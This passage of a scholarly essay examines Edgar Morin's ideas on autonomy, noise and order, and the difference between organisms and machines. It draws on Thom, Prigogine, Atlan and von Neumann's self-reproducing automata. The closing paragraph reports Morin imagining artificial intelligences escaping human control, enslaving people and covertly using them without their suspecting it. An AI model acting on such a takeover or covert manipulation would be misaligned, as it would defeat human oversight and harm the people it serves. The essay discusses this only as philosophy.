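| Eco | The environment takes part in its organization | Insects feed it, and the changing length of the day helps to time its journeys |
| Re | All of this has to happen again and again | It renews proteins daily and feathers yearly, and it breeds |

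The three terms in brackets describe the swallow's "self". A species lasts through its genes and an individual through its own life, and Morin wants "auto" to include both. He applies "ego" even to bacteria, so the term does not imply awareness. "Eco" is outside the brackets because insects and daylight are not parts of the bird, though its organization would fail without them.

This is why Morin says that greater autonomy brings greater dependence. A pebble needs nothing and does nothing for itself. A swallow keeps its body at around 40 °C whatever the weather, so it has to keep eating to replace the heat it loses. It can escape the northern winter, but only if there are insects along thousands of kilometres of its route. Each new ability to act independently needs energy, materials or information from outside. Human beings depend on other people for language and years of teaching before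 they can make most of their own decisions.

This is too simple as a law. A tapeworm depends almost completely on its host and gains little freedom from that dependence. A cactus that stores water depends less on any particular shower than a plant without reserves does. More independent organisms often draw on more things while relying less on each one. The part of Morin's claim that holds generally is that nothing can organize itself in isolation, which von Foerster had already argued.

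An organism depends on its surroundings, but they also disturb it. A storm may blow a swallow to a new nesting site, or kill it. Morin's theory of auto-eco-organization therefore needs the idea that a system can make use of an accident.

### Thom's attack

In September 1980 the mathematician René Thom attacked that idea in the French journal *Le Débat*. Thom had won the Fields Medal in 1958 and was known for catastrophe theory, which describes how gradual changes in conditions can produce sudden jumps. His article, "Halte au hasard, silence au bruit" ("Stop chance, silence noise"), named *La Méthode*, Atlan's *Entre le cristal et la fumée*, Monod's *Chance and Necessity*, and *La Nouvelle Alliance* by the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the philosopher Isabelle Stengers. Pena-Vega lists Thom among those who debated ideas in Morin's seminar, and volume 1 of *La Méthode* quotes him with approval.

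Crapanzano (2018) follows the quarrel in detail in *Lo 'scalpo' di Laplace e la 'diserzione' della complessità*. Thom accused all these writers of outrageously glorifying chance, noise and fluctuation. He argued that to call an event random is only to admit that one has not described it, so chance is an empty notion that can explain nothing. In his view, a small fluctuation may tip an unstable system into one of several possible states, but it does not create those states. He mocked Prigogine for supposing, in effect, that the spark that burns down a forest also creates the new one. He was willing to accept Atlan's order from noise, but not as an explanation.

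Prigogine replied in the November–December issue. He was surprised to be grouped with Monod, whose views he had opposed, and he argued that deterministic equations describe only the average result of a large population of fluctuating events. Morin's reply in the same issue, "Au-delà du déterminisme: le dialogue de l'ordre et du désordre" ("Beyond Determinism: The Dialogue of Order and Disorder"), held that nothing new could arise in a completely ordered universe and that nothing could hold together in a completely disordered one. Thom's accusation does not fit what Morin had written three years earlier, in volume 1, that "it is not noise which creates new information". He said there that new information comes from noise together with an existing organization, its information and its interactions.

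Atlan answered in 1981 with "Postulats métaphysiques et méthodes de recherche" ("Metaphysical Postulates and Methods of Research"). Thom's objection applies less to Atlan's theory than to Morin's, because Atlan's does not require events without causes. A cosmic ray that alters a gene may have definite causes, but it is still noise for the organism because an observer could not predict it from the organism's own workings.

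Thom and Prigogine both discussed the "baker's transformation", which shows how little may depend on whether the world is deterministic. The transformation repeatedly stretches a square to twice its length and folds it back into a square. The rule is deterministic, but each stretch doubles any error about where a point started, so an error of a thousandth of the square's width grows to the full width in ten steps. Thom regarded this as a limit on our descriptions that better mathematics might overcome. Crapanzano, who sympathizes with Prigogine, replies that Thom's confidence is itself a metaphysical faith.

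### Does noise create order?

Thom is right about the cubes. Shaking the same box differently will give much the same kind of result, but changing the magnets will give pairs, an elaborate structure or nothing at all. The shaking lets the cubes meet, and the magnets determine what they can form. Von Foerster himself traced the order to the built-in properties of the elements, so in his example noise brings about order that the structure already allows.

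In evolution noise contributes more, as a source of novelty, though it never produces order by itself. A gene 1,000 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁶⁰², and the chemistry of DNA allows every one of them. A mutation does only release a possibility, but that does not explain why this sequence appeared rather than another. The accident itself is part of the explanation, since a different one might have started a different line of descent. The rest is due to the cell that copied the change and to natural selection. Without selection, mutations would mostly accumulate as damage.

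Atlan's H cannot distinguish a mutation that gives an animal better colour vision from one that ruins a spare gene if both increase variety by the same amount. To tell them apart, a biologist has to find out what each mutation does for the animal. This is close to the question of meaning, which Shannon could leave to the people using the telephone.

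## Why Morin held that living beings differ from artificial machines

Morin argued that organisms and artificial machines last in opposite ways, building on von Neumann's point that living automata can work amid disorder. An organism can survive, or even use, an accident that would often stop an engine. Morin gave more weight to a second argument, about where a machine's parts and plan come from. Later he took up von Foerster's distinction between machines whose behaviour is easy to predict and those whose behaviour is not.

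### Wear and repair

For Morin, an artificial machine resists decay because engineers build it from durable components that stay the same. An organism is made of much less durable materials. Its molecules break down and its cells die all the time, and it lasts by replacing them. Morin quotes the American physiologist Walter Cannon, who marvelled in 1932 that a body made of unreliable materials could stay constant in conditions that ought to disturb it. Cannon called this constancy homeostasis.

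A device that needs all its parts is less reliable than any one of them. If it has 1,000 parts and each has a 99.9% chance of lasting the year, the chance that they all do is about 37%. Von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, suspected that reliability also explained the size of early computers. He noted that the vacuum tube was far larger than the neuron and used far more energy. Both used much more energy than the minimum thermodynamics allows, so physics alone did not seem to explain the difference.

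In a 1948 lecture, John von Neumann noted that engineers and organisms treat errors in opposite ways. Engineers make a fault as conspicuous as possible so that somebody can find and repair it before a second one makes the first harder to diagnose, whereas an organism limits the harm and keeps functioning.

Von Neumann then worked out how engineers could do something similar. Suppose three units do the same calculation, and each independently gets it wrong 10% of the time. If a voter takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only when two or three units err:

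3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The error rate falls from 10% to 2.8% if the voter never errs. If the voter errs 1% of the time, the total is about 3.7%, and adding units cannot bring it below 1%. Von Neumann proposed spreading the voting as well, by carrying each signal on a bundle of lines instead of one. With poor components, a bundle might need thousands of lines.

Morin's statement that artificial machines "can neither exist nor function with disorder" is too strong. Computer memories correct flipped bits, and airliners carry several flight computers in case one fails. Engineers sometimes even add disorder on purpose, for example by switching off random units of a neural network during training, which helps it handle cases that were not in its training data.

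Redundancy does not stop wear, though. In another invented case, each unit has a 10% chance of breaking down permanently each year, and nobody replaces the broken ones.

| Years without repair | A single unit still works | At least two of three still work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 63% |
| 10 | 35% | 28% |

After seven years, the triple system is less likely to be working than a single unit, because it needs two of its three units to work. If somebody replaces the broken units every year, the triple system's chance of getting through the next year stays at 97%. Morin's argument about reliability therefore holds only as a point about renewal. Data centres routinely replace failed disks, but they need technicians and factory-made disks to do it, whereas an organism makes its own replacements out of food.

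Organisms also wear out. In the interview *Edgar Morin construire des objets de connaissances*, Morin recalls revising his early book on death after reading the British chemist Leslie Orgel, who argued that errors must accumulate in a cell as information passes from DNA to RNA to protein. Biologists have since looked for other causes of ageing, but Orgel's general point that a body repairs itself imperfectly, and that its repair machinery also needs repair, still holds.

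### What a machine gets from outside

Morin's main argument is that artificial machines lack generativity, by which he means an organization that produces its own means of production, and itself. He allows that they can become very good at generating power, handling information and running unattended. But in 1977 he wrote that even the most advanced artificial machine could not regenerate, repair, reproduce or organize itself, although the simplest bacterium does all of these. People supply the machine's parts, assemble it, write its program and control it.

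He sets out the contrast in a table, but its two sides are the star and the device, not the organism and the device. He then explains that living beings come in between. Putting his table and his explanation together gives this:

| | Stars and eddies | Living beings | Artificial machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| How they form | Spontaneously | Spontaneously, but also from an inherited plan | From a plan that people made beforehand |
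| Disorder | They exist and work in it | Their order is bound up with it | They cannot work with it |
| What they produce first | Themselves | Themselves, and then offspring | Goods or performances for somebody else |
| Creating or copying | Creating | Both | Copying |

Morin thought that the combination of copying and creating in reproduction was peculiar to life. Organisms also copy, as a bacterium does very accurately with its DNA, so his distinction was not simply that organisms create and machines copy. He also thought that an organization could lose its creative side. Rhuthmos quotes a passage in which he says that genesis "falls asleep" once production merely repeats and fabricates. By that standard, a rigid bureaucracy would have something in common with a stamping press, even though it consists of living people.

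Morin also holds that a bacterium needs its surroundings to exist, while a factory machine needs them only to work. A bacterium without food decomposes, but an idle factory machine stays in one piece and becomes, Morin says, a mere thing. Counting only what goes in and comes out would miss this difference and make the machine look more open to the world than the bacterium, since the machine takes in energy, materials and a program, and gives out goods, waste and signals.

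Dormant organisms show that the need for a constant flow of energy is less general than Morin thought. Bacterial spores can survive for years with no detectable activity, and clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for decades. By Morin's test, they would be things while dormant. Their ability to start up again when conditions improve does not distinguish them from a computer, which can also be switched back on. But a reviving spore also grows and repairs the damage it suffered while dormant, which a computer does not do, so here too self-renewal distinguishes living beings from machines.

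### Machines that copy themselves

Von Neumann had already shown that nothing in logic prevents a machine from reproducing. In his first version, the automaton floats among a stock of spare parts. It has a constructor, which can build anything for which it has a description, a copier, which duplicates descriptions, and a controller, which runs the other two. It also carries a tape that describes all three. Reproduction then goes as follows:

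1. The constructor reads the tape and builds a second constructor, copier and controller from the spare parts.
2. The copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
3. The controller inserts the new tape into the new machine and releases it.

Using the tape twice, first as instructions and then as an object to copy, avoids an endless regress. Otherwise the description would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, though biologists did not know this when von Neumann presented the idea in 1948. A copying error in the tape can also pass to later generations, as a mutation does.

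Von Neumann thought that automata below a certain threshold of complexity can build only things simpler than themselves, while those above it can build things at least as complex as themselves. This is hard to reconcile with Morin's remark that human intelligence is "incapable of creating what creates", if he meant that it always would be. But Morin cited von Neumann's book, and he also wrote that cybernetic devices "do not (yet?) have any deep self", so he seems to have been describing the machines of his day without ruling out that later ones might differ.

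Morin still has a good reply to von Neumann. The automaton finds its parts ready-made, and von Neumann admitted that taking them for granted left out half of the problem, perhaps the more important half. The automaton could also make a perfect copy of itself and still rust, because reproduction does not renew its own parts. A mule normally cannot reproduce, but it rebuilds its body every day.

Engineers have made some progress with physical versions. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell University built a robot from four motorized cubes that assembled a copy of itself in about two and a half minutes, though people had to put the extra cubes within its reach. RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer began at the University of Bath, printed the plastic parts for a second printer in 2008, but people supplied the motors, electronics and metal rods and assembled the printer. In 2025 Lipson's group,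 by then at Columbia University, described robots made of magnetic bars that could grow by taking in more bars and could shed broken ones. The group criticized robot bodies for having so far remained closed systems, which is very close to Morin's own criticism.

Living material has gone further. In 2021 American researchers described small clusters of frog cells that pushed loose cells into heaps, some of which developed into new clusters that could do the same. The process depended mostly on the cells' own metabolism, and people supplied the loose cells. Nobody has yet built a machine that makes all its own parts, including its motors and chips, from raw materials. Chips are probably the hardest part to make, because they require enormous factories with suppliers in many countries.

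### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster called a machine trivial if the same input always gives the same output. In a non-trivial machine, the output also depends on an internal state, which earlier inputs may have changed. Morin did not need these terms for his argument in volume 1, and the index of the English translation has no entry for them. He used them later in *Introduction à la pensée complexe* (1990), in a section of the chapter on action called "La machine non triviale". There he counts people and societies as non-trivial machines, but adds that people behave like trivial ones much of the time, because social life requires it, and become least predictable in a crisis.

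A very small device is enough to meet von Foerster's definition:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 | Gives 0 | Gives 1 and switches to state 2 |
| State 2 | Gives 1 | Gives 0 and switches to state 1 |

Starting in state 1, the inputs A, A, B, A give 0, 0, 1, 1. The last A gives 1 instead of 0 because a B came before it. A push-button lamp works the same way, since a press turns it on or off depending on the press before. Any computer with a memory is non-trivial too.

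Such machines soon become hard to work out from outside. With two inputs and two outputs, there are only four possible trivial machines, but there are 256 possible tables of rules for a machine with two internal states and about 10²⁶ for one with ten. Yet anyone who has the right table and knows the starting state can predict every output. The device above therefore conforms fully to universal determinism, which Morin (2006), in *Restricted Complexity, General Complexity*, names as the first of three principles on which classical science rejected complexity.

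Von Foerster's distinction therefore cannot separate living beings from artificial machines. Morin might add that a living being changes its own rules as well as its state, but a neural network in training also changes the numbers that determine its outputs. Von Foerster's terms are more useful in his criticism of schools, which he accused of training unpredictable children to give predictable answers.

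### Creativity and the society behind the machine

In 1977 Morin granted that some computers performed superhuman intellectual operations, but he denied that artificial machines had "the least creativity". AI models have since found new mathematical proofs. If creativity means finding something that nobody knew, Morin's denial no longer holds. But he put creativity alongside *poiesis*, which for him means first of all the production of one's own being, and a machine does not produce its own being by finding a proof.

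Morin's claim that a machine's program comes from outside is also weaker now. Anthropic relies heavily on its AI model Claude to write the company's code, so such models now write some of the software around them. But engineers still direct and review the work, and Claude does not make the chips it runs on.

Morin's account allows an answer to both cases, because he placed the generativity of artificial machines "in the machinist society" and did not deny that they had any connection with it. A machine on its own starts to run down as soon as it leaves the factory, but people repair it, replace it and bring out better models. It therefore takes part in a renewal that it does not carry out itself. On this view, a new proof would belong to a larger whole that includes the model, the engineers, the power stations and generations of mathematicians.

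That description is fair, but it is a weak defence, because one can credit society with anything a machine does. It also fits badly with Morin's own view that living beings gain autonomy through dependence. A human mathematician relies on teachers, a language and other people's theorems, and Morin would not conclude that she has no creativity of her own. A machine's dependence on society therefore cannot show that it has none either. He needs to point to what the machine would do without people. If everyone disappeared, bacteria would go on renewing themselves, while data centres would stop as their power failed and their parts wore out.

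Morin returned to the comparison in later volumes. In volume 3 (1986) he stressed that an artificial computer remains external to the people who made it, whereas a brain belongs to the being that uses it and evolved along with that being. In volume 5 (2001) he described the history of machines as one of growing autonomy. He wrote that life had been autonomous from the start, while machines began as tools, which depend on people for everything. Intelligent machines still could not reproduce, regenerate or free themselves from human beings, but he now thought it conceivable that they would repair themselves and eventually reproduce. He said Turing had foreseen this, though it was von Neumann who worked out how a machine could reproduce itself.

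By then Morin had also written that artificial intelligence would remain radically different from the human mind as long as it did not belong to a being that could feel. This condition is separate from self-production, since an eddy produces itself without feeling anything, and a machine might meet either condition without meeting the other.

Morin imagined one future in which machines take over tedious work and complex computers become partners people can argue with. He also imagined another in which artificial intelligences escape their enslavers and enslave them in turn. His verb for "enslave" was *asservir*, which is related to *asservissement*, the term he used in his chapter on command. He thought that even dominant machines might need human qualities they lacked, and might use people to supply those qualities without anyone suspecting it.
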